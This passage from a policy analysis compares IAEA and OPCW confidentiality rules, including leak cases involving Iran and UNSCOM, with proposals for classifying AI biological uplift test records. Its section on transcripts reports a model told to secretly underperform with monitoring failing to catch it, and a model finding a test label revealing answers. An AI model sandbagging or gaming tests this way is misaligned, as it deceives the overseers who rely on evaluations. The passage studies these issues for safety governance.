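Some of the two papers' content is known because Iran cited them in a 20-page letter complaining about leaks, which it sent to the agency in February 2021. At Iran's request, the IAEA circulated the letter as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to Iran, the papers let a state ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards-confidential, and the agency cannot then declassify it without that state's consent. This is close to the OPCW's rule of originator control.

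### What happens to a suspected employee

The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) forbid staff to disclose unpublished information they learned through their jobs to any person or government, unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it. Staff also may not use such information for private gain, and both restrictions continue after they leave. Iran quotes the same rule from a 2002 version of the regulations, and adds that departing staff must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

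The agency's Office of Internal Oversight Services investigates staff misconduct, which presumably includes leaks. The Director General can then impose any discipline he considers appropriate, including immediate dismissal for serious misconduct. An employee dismissed this way gets no notice, severance pay or repatriation grant. Under the 1975 scale, severance for a permanent employee with nine years' service was nine months' salary.

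An IAEA employee can appeal within the agency and then to an independent body, the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also ruled on Whelan's case against the OPCW.

The Director General decides whether to lift an employee's immunity, consulting the Board where appropriate. If the Director General is the suspect, the Board decides. Prosecution would still require a national law that covers the leak. Germany's failed proposal would have ensured that every member had one.

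### What a government can do about a leak

The OPCW's treaty annex has a section on breaches, and the OPCW publishes detailed steps for handling them. The IAEA's main public texts have no equivalent. When a state alleges a leak, they do not require the Director General to investigate. They also set no deadline and give the state no right to a report. The unpublished Board papers may include some of these requirements.

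The IAEA also appears to have no counterpart to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission. In its 2021 letter, Iran asked the agency to consider creating one on the OPCW's model and to develop a mechanism for complaints about current and former staff, which suggests that Iran knew of no existing version of either.

A government has two possible remedies for a leak under INFCIRC/153. It can ask the Board to consider a question about how the agency is applying the agreement. If negotiations fail, either side can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Since the duty of secrecy is part of the agreement, a dispute over a leak would probably qualify for arbitration, though no government appears to have tried this.

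INFCIRC/153 also provides for claims for damage caused by safeguards to be settled under international law. The OPCW's treaty, by contrast, exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. A government claiming against the IAEA over a leak would still have to prove that the agency was responsible and that the leak caused the damage, which could be very difficult if several other governments had the same document.

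Other members learn little about how the agency handles such cases. In 1997, the Board asked the Director General to update it periodically on the confidentiality regime, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). The agency's public reports to the General Conference also cover information security. The report for 2025 describes training and computer defences, but its information security section does not give the number of suspected leaks, investigations or penalties.

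### An inspector before the US Senate

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a research reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Twelve days later, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that safeguards could not be relied on to stop Iraq from using the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. He said that inspectors checked the material a country declared, and that Iraq might be able to irradiate undeclared uranium between their visits.

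Director General Sigvard Eklund replied that Richter had never inspected Osirak and that the safeguards were effective. The agency also said it had planned to monitor the reactor more closely once it was running.

It is unclear how much of Richter's testimony was confidential. Anyone could have made some of his criticisms after reading the published safeguards rules. But the staff regulations barred him from disclosing any unpublished information he had learned at work without permission, even if it was harmless. Because he had resigned, the agency could no longer dismiss him, and it does not appear to have taken further action.

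Richter's general warning was partly right, although the secret Iraqi programme exposed in 1991 relied mainly on enriching uranium, not on making plutonium at Osirak. A tester at an AI body might likewise believe that the official uplift tests were too weak to detect dangerous help, and a ban on telling outsiders could then protect a bad test from outside scrutiny.

### Restricted reports that reach the press

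The most frequent known leaks from the IAEA are reports about Iran that it sends to member governments. Iran complained in 2005 that Western media were publishing confidential reports before the Board had met to discuss them.

The leaks continued in December 2020, when Reuters obtained a report on Iran's plans to install three more groups of advanced centrifuges at Natanz, according to Press TV's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). Iran's envoy in Vienna promised to pursue the leak through legal channels (IRNA's *Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*), but it is unclear whether Iran did so. In October 2021, an Iranian nuclear official called such disclosures routine and threatened to review Iran's dealings with the agency, though he said basic safeguards would continue (IRNA's *Iran urges IAEA to halt disclosure about confidential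 information* (2021)).

*IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (Reuters, 2025) describes another confidential report that Reuters had seen. In it, the IAEA concluded that three sites were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s.

On 13 November 2026, the agency circulated a 13-page restricted report on its lack of access in Iran. Bloomberg saw a copy (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*), and the Associated Press obtained one and reported on it the same day (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

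The journalists' statements show that these reports leaked, but not who leaked them. Iran blames the way the agency distributes them. In its 2021 letter, Iran claimed that more than 1,000 people could read the reports on GovAtom, a website for member states, and that some still had active accounts after leaving their countries' missions. If this is accurate, investigators would have many suspects, most of them diplomats, whom the Director General has no power to discipline.

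Iran wanted the agency to send the reports only to Board members. This would mean fewer readers, but the 35 governments on the Board include some of those with the strongest interest in publicising accusations against Iran.

The Board often makes its reports on Iran public later, so an early leak may reveal little that would have stayed secret. Iran also objects to that practice, because even summarised information about its nuclear material needs its consent. It says a summary means total amounts and a list of facilities, while the agency publishes quantities down to the gram and details of how facilities are built and run.

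Iran has a reasonable argument about publication but a weaker one about what the Board may see, because governors cannot judge whether uranium is missing without knowing how much there should be. The Board wanted the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's uranium, and an inventory of its centrifuges (IAEA, 2026).

### Two annual reports on a public website

The IAEA's annual safeguards reports cover many countries, so a leak can affect governments that have no dispute with the agency. The website Arms Control Law hosts the full text of two of these reports, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) and *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016). Both are marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only".

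In each case, the Director General asked the Board to release only the first two parts, which contain the overall conclusions and some background. These take up about 20 of more than 80 pages. According to the tables of contents, the remaining pages include an estimate of what safeguards cost in each state and an appendix of inspection data by state.

It is unclear how the website got the reports or whether the Board later lifted the restrictions. The markings show how the agency wanted governments to treat the reports when it sent them out, but they do not prove that any particular person broke the rules.

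The data in these reports would not help anyone build a weapon, but they could reveal which countries the agency inspects most. That might embarrass a government or help it argue that the agency treats it unfairly.

### Intrusions and documents in Iran's hands

In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. It demanded that the experts call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The agency said the hackers had taken the details from an old server it had already shut down. Director General Yukiya Amano said he did not believe the hackers had obtained sensitive safeguards information.

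The hackers apparently got an address list but no inspection records. The list could still help someone send convincing fraudulent emails to nuclear experts. The breach also shows the danger of leaving data on equipment no longer in use.

The IAEA said in 2013 that malware had infected some of its computers in Vienna but had not affected data on its network. In 2011, diplomats said the agency was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops during visits. An inspected state has an unusually good opportunity to tamper with these devices because inspectors may have to leave them outside sensitive areas.

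In a more serious case, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA files in the 2000s and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. The evidence came from a nuclear archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran in 2018, so it passed through a government hostile to Iran. But Rafael Grossi, the agency's current Director General, later said that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, according to *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an online encyclopedia article.

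It is unclear whether Iran got the IAEA documents from a hacker, an employee or another government. An inspected state that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare an innocent explanation or clean up a site before they arrive. Similarly, a government that obtained an AI body's test tasks in advance could train its system to do badly on those tasks while keeping its other dangerous abilities.

The IAEA keeps its more highly classified safeguards information on a network that is not connected to the internet, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency reports a rise in both criminal and targeted attempts to break in, and it has improved its ability to detect attacks on its internet-facing network.

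### Spying through the UN Special Commission in Iraq

A government might fear that inspectors are collecting information for its enemies, which would be worse than a careless leak. This happened in Iraq in the 1990s, through the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) rather than the IAEA. The UN Security Council created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work.

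UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments, including the United States. Iraq was hiding weapons documents and equipment, so inspectors began intercepting Iraqi communications to find them. They needed American help to collect and decode the communications, which could also reveal how the Iraqi leadership protected itself. That information was useful to the United States, which wanted to remove Saddam Hussein.

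Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission.

The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and the Iraqi government refused to let UNSCOM back. Weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002, under a new commission whose staff were employed by the United Nations rather than on loan from governments. Spying was only one cause of the breakdown. Iraq had also obstructed inspections for years and wanted an end to sanctions.

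The UNSCOM case shows that a powerful government can misuse international inspections, but it is not evidence that the IAEA has done what Iran accuses it of. IAEA inspectors are agency employees who are forbidden to take instructions from governments. That makes misuse harder, though an employee could still secretly work for an intelligence service.

An AI body that borrowed its testers from national institutes would be closer to UNSCOM in this respect. Only a few countries have many people who can run advanced uplift tests, so borrowing staff from those countries' institutes would be tempting.

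### Iran's accusations

In June 2025, Iran's intelligence ministry said it had obtained a large collection of secret Israeli documents. Iranian media then reported that some of the documents showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. The outlets also published what they described as correspondence showing close cooperation between Grossi and Israeli officials.

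Nobody outside Iran appears to have authenticated the documents, though the encyclopedia article on the disclosure presents the claim about the scientists as fact. The article lists six men, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who Western governments say led Iran's earlier weapons work and who was killed in 2020. Even a genuine Israeli list of names would not show that the names came from the IAEA. Israel had its own spies in Iran, and a 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution had publicly named Fakhrizadeh and another of the six, Fereydoon Abbasi.

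Iran has since claimed that earlier leaks from the IAEA helped saboteurs attack nuclear facilities, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Two months later, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the reward could prompt inspectors to gather intelligence for Washington, according to The Business Times. Iran also asked the agency to keep its work confidential, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian-language account of the agency's November report.

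| Accusation | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted reports on Iran reach the press early | News agencies openly say that they have seen them | Proof of who supplied them |
| The IAEA gave Israel the names of scientists | Documents that Iran says it took from Israel | Independent confirmation that they are genuine and that the agency was the source |
| Leaks from the IAEA helped saboteurs | Iran's own statements | A public account linking specific leaked information to a specific attack |
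| The US reward could turn inspectors into spies | The United States did offer the reward | Evidence that any inspector responded |

The concern about the reward is reasonable even without such evidence, because an inspector who sold secrets for $20 million would have little reason to worry about losing nine months' severance pay.

The IAEA's public answers have been fairly general. In June 2025, Grossi denied that an agency report had caused the war and said the report had contained little new. After the United States announced its reward, he assured Iran in a letter that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. The agency does not appear to have published a detailed response to the documents about the scientists.

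The IAEA would find it difficult to convince Iran that it had not passed information to Israel. It could say that it had searched its records and found no such transfer, but Iran would have to trust the search. Opening the records to Iran might expose other countries' secrets. An independent commission with access to the files could help, though Iran would also have to trust its members.

Iran also complains about the information the IAEA receives. In a 2025 communication circulated by the IAEA, Iran accused Grossi of repeatedly relying on unreliable and inauthentic material. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA safeguards under pressure*, that anonymous intelligence from governments has helped politicise safeguards. Neither statement is evidence that the agency sends Iran's secrets to Israel, because both concern information going to the agency.

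### How Iran suspended cooperation

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States joined the attacks later that month. On 25 June, the Iranian parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law, which took effect a week later, made future inspections conditional on the security of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists and on approval from the Supreme National Security Council. The speaker of parliament criticised the agency for failing to condemn the attacks.

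The IAEA's remaining inspectors left Iran in early July. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister signed an agreement on procedures for resuming inspections. Until then, inspectors had been able to visit only one safeguarded nuclear facility since the attacks, the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2025). Iran said inspections resumed at some facilities under the agreement. It ended the agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium (Colorado Politics, *Iran ends cooperation with UN watchdog IAEA seeking nuclear inspections*, 2025).

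Iran told the IAEA on 2 February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Another war began later that month. In September, the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month, but by mid-November they had still not entered the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Before June 2025, they had inspected sites in Iran almost every day. They can no longer verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency's rules require them to check every month. With further enrichment, this would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés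 à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan.

On 15 November, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. He added that the agency probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Gharibabadi was Iran's envoy in Vienna in 2021 and signed the letter complaining about leaks.

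### When suspicion is enough

It is impossible to know how much the alleged leaks contributed to Iran's decision. The attacks alone gave Iran a strong reason to hide its remaining uranium, and refusing inspections also gives it leverage in negotiations over sanctions. If it has diverted material to a weapons programme, an accusation against inspectors would be a convenient excuse.

But Iran did not have to prove a leak before it closed its sites. INFCIRC/153 has no clause that lets a country stop inspections because it suspects a leak, and the Board can find a country that does so in breach. Inspectors still can't enter the closed sites. The country decides whether its suspicion is strong enough to act on, while the agency has to show that no leak happened.

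A country can also reasonably fear a leak even if none has happened before. Suppose Iran has moved its uranium to a tunnel that Israel does not know about. If Iran tells the IAEA, a single leak could lead to an air strike, so Iran might decide that even a 5% chance of one is too high. A country that does not expect an attack might accept the same chance of the same information leaking.

A government might similarly fear that uplift testers would tell a rival how capable its best AI system was or how to break into it. It could then refuse to provide its next system, and the testing body could not physically force it to. Sixteen months without access, as in Iran, would probably be long enough for the disputed system to become obsolete and for the government to replace it with one that outsiders had never tested.

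An agreed procedure for investigating suspected leaks could make such a refusal harder to justify. For example, the government could have a right to an independent investigation within a few weeks. In the meantime, testing would continue at a site under its control, and no new records would leave the country. If it still refused access, other governments would at least know that it had rejected a way to protect its secrets.

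## What an AI uplift test record contains and how it would be classified

The harm from a leak would depend on which part of the uplift test record got out, so an international body would have to divide the record into layers and choose a classification level for each.

### The layers of a test record

| Layer | Who could be harmed by disclosure | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail finding | The developer of a system that fails | Governments checking compliance; a weapons maker choosing a system |
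| Effect size, with its margin of error | The developer; the public, if the effect is large | Governments and safety researchers; a weapons maker comparing systems |
| Test design, such as the number of participants and the time limit | The public, if a developer uses it to prepare a system for the test | Outside experts judging whether the test could detect uplift |
| Task list | The public | Reviewers; a weapons maker learning which steps are difficult; a developer who wants to cheat |
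| Prompts and elicitation methods | The public; the developer, whose safeguards may be easier to defeat | Reviewers; anyone trying to get dangerous help from the system |
| Transcripts | The public; participants, whose privacy is at stake | Reviewers; a weapons maker |
| Grading notes | The public | Reviewers; a weapons maker checking which answers are right |
| The model, or access to it | The public; the developer | Reviewers repeating the test; thieves and rival developers |

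Elicitation means getting the best performance a system can give, for example through careful prompting or extra software. Testers need it to avoid underestimating a system, but a weapons maker could use the same techniques.

An expert's grading notes could be as useful to a weapons maker as the transcripts. A novice who gets ten answers from an AI system may not be able to tell which ones are wrong, and the notes would identify the mistakes.

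The list includes the model itself, although the test does not produce it. A sceptical government might want to repeat the test, and would need access to the model.

### A trial with 153 novices

A published study illustrates these layers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems help beginners do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, either to a group of 77 that could use AI systems and the internet or to a group of 76 that could use only the internet.

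The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They had five tasks, three of which formed a core series modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. The AI group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

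Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been higher than the internet group's.

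The researchers sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence, far more than actually did. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures in the same study look less reassuring. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also devised a pooled analysis and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the interval around that estimate included no effect.

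A government with these data could truthfully report "no significant uplift". Another government that saw only those words would not know that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, or that the AI group had got further through the task. The finding needs to come with the effect size and margin of error, even if that means classifying all three more strictly.

Results also depend heavily on the type of test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did coding tasks on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, but on one set of long virology tasks, novices scored similarly with and without it. According to METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants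 in the laboratory trial could use o3, but few finished.

These results are compatible because answering a question about a laboratory problem is different from fixing it by hand. But a government could choose the type of test that suited it, so other governments would need to know the test design to interpret any score.

### What the researchers published

Hong and colleagues' paper describes each task in their trial and what counted as success, and gives detailed results. The researchers also published their analysis plan, their code, and an appendix to the plan they had registered before the trial.

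Some of the record would help a sceptic without helping a weapons maker. A statistician divided the participants into groups using random numbers that an American government agency publishes at fixed times. The team had announced beforehand which times it would use, so it could not try several divisions and keep the most convenient one. An AI body could ask every government for the same evidence.

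The researchers also disclosed that they had lowered the passing mark for one task after the trial ended. They did this before they learned which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group. A government that reported only its final result could leave out such a change.

The paper's list of available material does not include the transcripts or data on individual participants, and the paper gives no reason. Possible reasons are the danger of the content and the participants' privacy. The researchers studied the transcripts and summarised them in general terms, reporting, for example, that the AI systems gave useful step-by-step instructions for one task but often made mistakes in another.

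An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the study and authorised its release. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on the board. The board may well have made the right decision, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a board that the testers had set up.

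Publishing effect sizes has benefits too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Governments planning for outbreaks would want to know about such a result.

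The researchers could publish so much partly because they had designed the trial to be safe. They used harmless materials and kept the materials for different tasks unrelated. This made the trial less realistic, and they warn that the results do not show whether a novice could carry out a complete project, which is what a government worried about weapons would most want to know.

### What AI companies publish and hold back

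Most leading developers publish a report on the safety tests of each new system, including tests for chemical and biological misuse, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). These reports, often called system cards, are a rough guide to which layers of a test record companies already consider safe to disclose.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states the overall finding that OpenAI treats the system as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. It also describes each test and usually gives the number of questions, the score that would cause concern and the system's score. On 322 virology questions, for instance, Astra scored about 56%, above the 31% that OpenAI uses as an estimate of strong expert performance. The card mentions earlier laboratory uplift studies but reports no new ones.

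OpenAI has never published a set of 60 test questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and three of its newer tests use unpublished experimental data from outside scientists. Its main stated concern is that a system could have seen the answers during training. This reason for secrecy would no longer apply once OpenAI stopped using a test, but the questions themselves could still be dangerous.

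The score on the same 60 questions can depend heavily on the grading rules. Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%, but it refused to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating Astra's knowledge, the score rose to 90%. A government could move its system across the limit by changing that rule, so the test design that other governments see should include it.

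Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, like the company's other recent cards, puts its conclusion in the opening summary. Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the first. It concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5, but with less confidence, and said that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A weapons maker could learn from this which system to look for, although the public gets a version with safeguards.

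Anthropic has also disclosed the outlines of its uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The accounting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scoring guide. The institute listed no such trials for the other six companies it assessed, including OpenAI. For a later trial on a catastrophic scenario, the third-party summary *CB Threat Models* reports only the overall result, which was that no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible and heavily dependent on the AI system's help.

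Disclosure on this scale lets outsiders ask useful questions. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion about a later system, Claude Mythos 5.1, and noted that, as far as it knew, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. But reviewers working from a system card cannot check whether the graders marked a particular answer correctly.

### Would the transcripts settle a dispute?

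Reading transcripts can reveal faults in a test that its scores don't show. OpenAI retired a test partly because its staff found in the transcripts that early versions of the system had discovered a label in the test software showing how many correct answers each question had.

Transcripts are much weaker evidence that a system did not deliberately underperform. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. OpenAI then removed that instruction from the transcripts and gave them to the first stage of its automated monitoring, which caught almost none of the deliberate errors. Human experts might do better, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a system that secretly underperformed.

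A government could share the complete transcript of a test in which it had secretly told the system to fail, which weakens the case for sending transcripts to many governments. The other governments would take on the risk of a leak and still not know whether the low score reflected the system's real ability. A few reviewers with supervised access to the system could run new tests, which would be harder to fake.

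### A level for each layer

The OPCW's three levels are a reasonable starting point. The table applies them to the 2025 laboratory trial and to a hypothetical government test that uses real weapons-related tasks.

| Layer | The 2025 trial | Test with weapons-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail finding | Unclassified | RESTRICTED |
| Effect size | Unclassified | PROTECTED |
| Test design | Unclassified | RESTRICTED after the test, PROTECTED before it |
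| Task list | Unclassified | HIGHLY PROTECTED |
| Prompts and elicitation methods | PROTECTED | HIGHLY PROTECTED |
| Transcripts | PROTECTED | HIGHLY PROTECTED |
| Grading notes | RESTRICTED | HIGHLY PROTECTED |
| Model, or access without safeguards | HIGHLY PROTECTED | HIGHLY PROTECTED, with no copy leaving the developer |

A pass or fail finding fits the RESTRICTED level because a leak might embarrass a government or a company but would give a weapons maker little beyond what system cards already disclose. The effect size is more sensitive, since it could show which of several systems helps most.

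The classification level should be the same whatever the test finds. If large effects were classified more strictly than small ones, anyone who saw the marking on the file could guess the result. Governments also should not publish only the findings that clear their own systems, because readers could then infer the results that were withheld.

The test design needs more protection before the test than afterwards, since a developer who knew it in advance could prepare the system. The OPCW suggests classifying inspection plans as PROTECTED. After the test, other governments need the design to judge the result. The design reveals little as long as the tasks are kept in a separate file.

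In a test with real weapons-related tasks, everything from the task list to the grading notes could directly help someone build a weapon. A leak could therefore cause serious damage to the aims of an agreement meant to prevent that, so the record meets the OPCW's definition of HIGHLY PROTECTED.

The 2025 trial's transcripts are harder to classify. Most of them probably contain ordinary laboratory advice that a student could find elsewhere. But the AI systems had no safety classifiers, and the participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which suggests more than 60,000 prompts in total. A reviewer who spent one minute on each prompt and its answer would need over 1,000 hours to confirm that they were all harmless. Until someone has checked them, PROTECTED is a sensible precaution. The grading notes can be classified lower because instruments measured most of the results and the passing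 marks are already public.

Even the OPCW's highest classification level, HIGHLY PROTECTED, is not enough for the AI model itself, because some files at that level go to every OPCW member. No government would agree to rules that could send its rivals a working copy of its best AI system.

### Why the supplier should not have the last word

Originator control suits a customer list because the list's owner wants to protect it. But a government that supplied a dangerous transcript would bear only a small part of the harm if the transcript leaked.

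Suppose that publishing a transcript would be worth 10 units to the government that supplied it, perhaps because the transcript disproves an accusation. The expected harm from misuse is 100 units worldwide, of which 5 would fall on that government's own people. The government would gain 5 units on net, while everyone else would lose 95. It could decide to publish without malice, and may not realise how dangerous the transcript is.

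A government whose institute had tested a foreign company's system might also release the worst answers to embarrass a rival.

Defenders of the OPCW's approach could reply that its criteria already cover this kind of harm. The criteria count damage to the Convention's aims and to the interests of any member state or its citizens, whether or not that state supplied the information. The OPCW has 193 members, so this covers nearly everyone who could be a victim. The Policy also says that states should consider these criteria when they choose a classification level.

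This is a good answer to the criticism that the OPCW's definitions are too narrow, and an AI body could adopt them with few changes. But it does not address who applies them, because the supplying state can still have the classification level lowered when the criteria clearly call for the highest.

The OPCW's rules also do little to control a government's own copy of the information it supplies. The Convention requires a government to protect confidential information it receives from the OPCW, but not records it already had. Under similar rules, if an AI body refused to lower a transcript's classification level, the government that supplied it could publish its own copy. To prevent this, an AI agreement would have to restrict what governments do with their own test records, which many would see as much more intrusive than letting in inspectors.

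Governments may seldom want to publish anything that could help build a weapon, since they could be the target, so in most cases they would probably classify too much. Originator control would not prevent this, because a government could give a harmless effect size the highest classification level and refuse every request to lower it. Forecasters and health agencies would then lose information they could use.

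A minimum level for the dangerous layers would guard against the rarer but more serious mistake of protecting them too little. The supplier could ask for more protection but not less. The body could likewise set a maximum for the harmless layers.

### Copies that never run out

Anyone with a transcript can make any number of exact copies, whereas a laboratory uses up part of a chemical sample and can destroy the rest.

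The records are also small. The heaviest AI user in the 2025 trial used about 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that AI systems process. Even if all 77 people in the AI group had used that many, the text would take up less than half a gigabyte and fit easily on a USB drive like the one in the Douma case.

Transcripts are easy to copy, but so are most of the OPCW's files, such as customer lists. The model is different because a thief with powerful enough computers to run it could ask it new questions for years without the developer knowing. A stolen diagram of a chemical plant shows only how one process works, and the thief still has to build the plant. OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra and restricts who can use them, mainly because the system can carry out cyberattacks, and an AI body should not create another copy that could be stolen.

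### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Documents that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. A list of tasks might reveal little about which ones matter most, and a table of success rates with the task names removed might also be harmless. Someone with both could see where novices usually fail and which of those failures an AI system helps them avoid.

Readers can easily combine findings from published system cards. Anthropic says that Opus 5 poses no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and describes Claude Sonnet 5 as less capable than its Opus and Mythos systems. A reader can roughly rank the company's systems from these statements without seeing any test questions. Anthropic presumably accepts this, and the ranking also helps customers and regulators. Intelligence services would be interested in a similar ranking of several countries' secret systems.

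The OPCW's rule on compilations helps when the Secretariat writes the compilation itself, but not when a reader combines the Secretariat's RESTRICTED summary with a company's system card and a scientific paper. Before releasing anything, an AI body would have to assess what the release would add to public information. It would also have to repeat that assessment after the release, because a later paper could make an old summary more revealing.

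Keeping the layers in separate files, each with different readers, would reduce the risk inside the body. But reviewers cannot judge a test properly without reading the tasks, transcripts and grading notes together, so at least a few people would have to see everything.

### How quickly results go out of date

AI systems change so fast that a test can be out of date before its results are published. During the eight-week trial in 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The paper appeared the following February, and the researchers warn that its results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst risk from the most advanced systems.

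A failed uplift test stays informative for longer than a passed one. If a 2025 system failed because it gave novices a lot of help, its successor would probably fail too, unless the developer had added better safeguards. A pass is a weaker guide to later systems, since a successor might give novices much more help. An AI body could therefore relax the secrecy of old passes fairly soon, but it should be more careful with old failures.

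How sensitive a test result is also depends on whether people can still use the system. A company can shut down a system that runs only on its own computers, and a weapons maker would then gain little from learning how well it performed. If the company has let people download the model, copies may remain in use indefinitely, so the result stays sensitive.

Transcripts can stay dangerous long after the AI system that produced them is obsolete. They would stop being sensitive only if the same information became widely available elsewhere or better defences made the weapon much less dangerous.

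The OPCW's default of indefinite classification suits transcripts and grading notes well. For pass or fail findings and effect sizes, an AI body could set a review date, such as two years after the test, and lower the classification level then unless someone showed a reason to keep it. A retired test question may have no value as a test but still teach someone something dangerous, so the body would need to judge those two things separately.

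## Who holds AI uplift results now and under what rules

Most uplift test records stay with the company that built the AI system. Outside evaluators and government institutes see parts of some records, usually because the company has agreed to it. But the European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can legally require test results from companies that offer their most capable systems in Europe, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that refuse. No single government controls the AI Office, so it is the closest existing equivalent to an international body that holds uplift results.

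### Developers and the evaluators they hire

A developer holds the full record of the tests it runs, along with the model. It can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks a transcript, but trade-secret law protects the developer's interests, not the public's. The developer can mostly decide what to publish, although export controls may cover some weapons-related technical data.

Several leading developers have also made security commitments under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed protection for a model's parameters, the numbers a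 thief would need to run a copy. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt those parameters, and run background checks on people who could access them.

The chapter's general precautions, such as controls on network access, would help protect transcripts and grading notes, but the chapter has no measures specifically for them. The security commitment also ends once the company lets the public download the model's parameters. At that point the parameters no longer need protection from theft, but the grading notes could still be dangerous.

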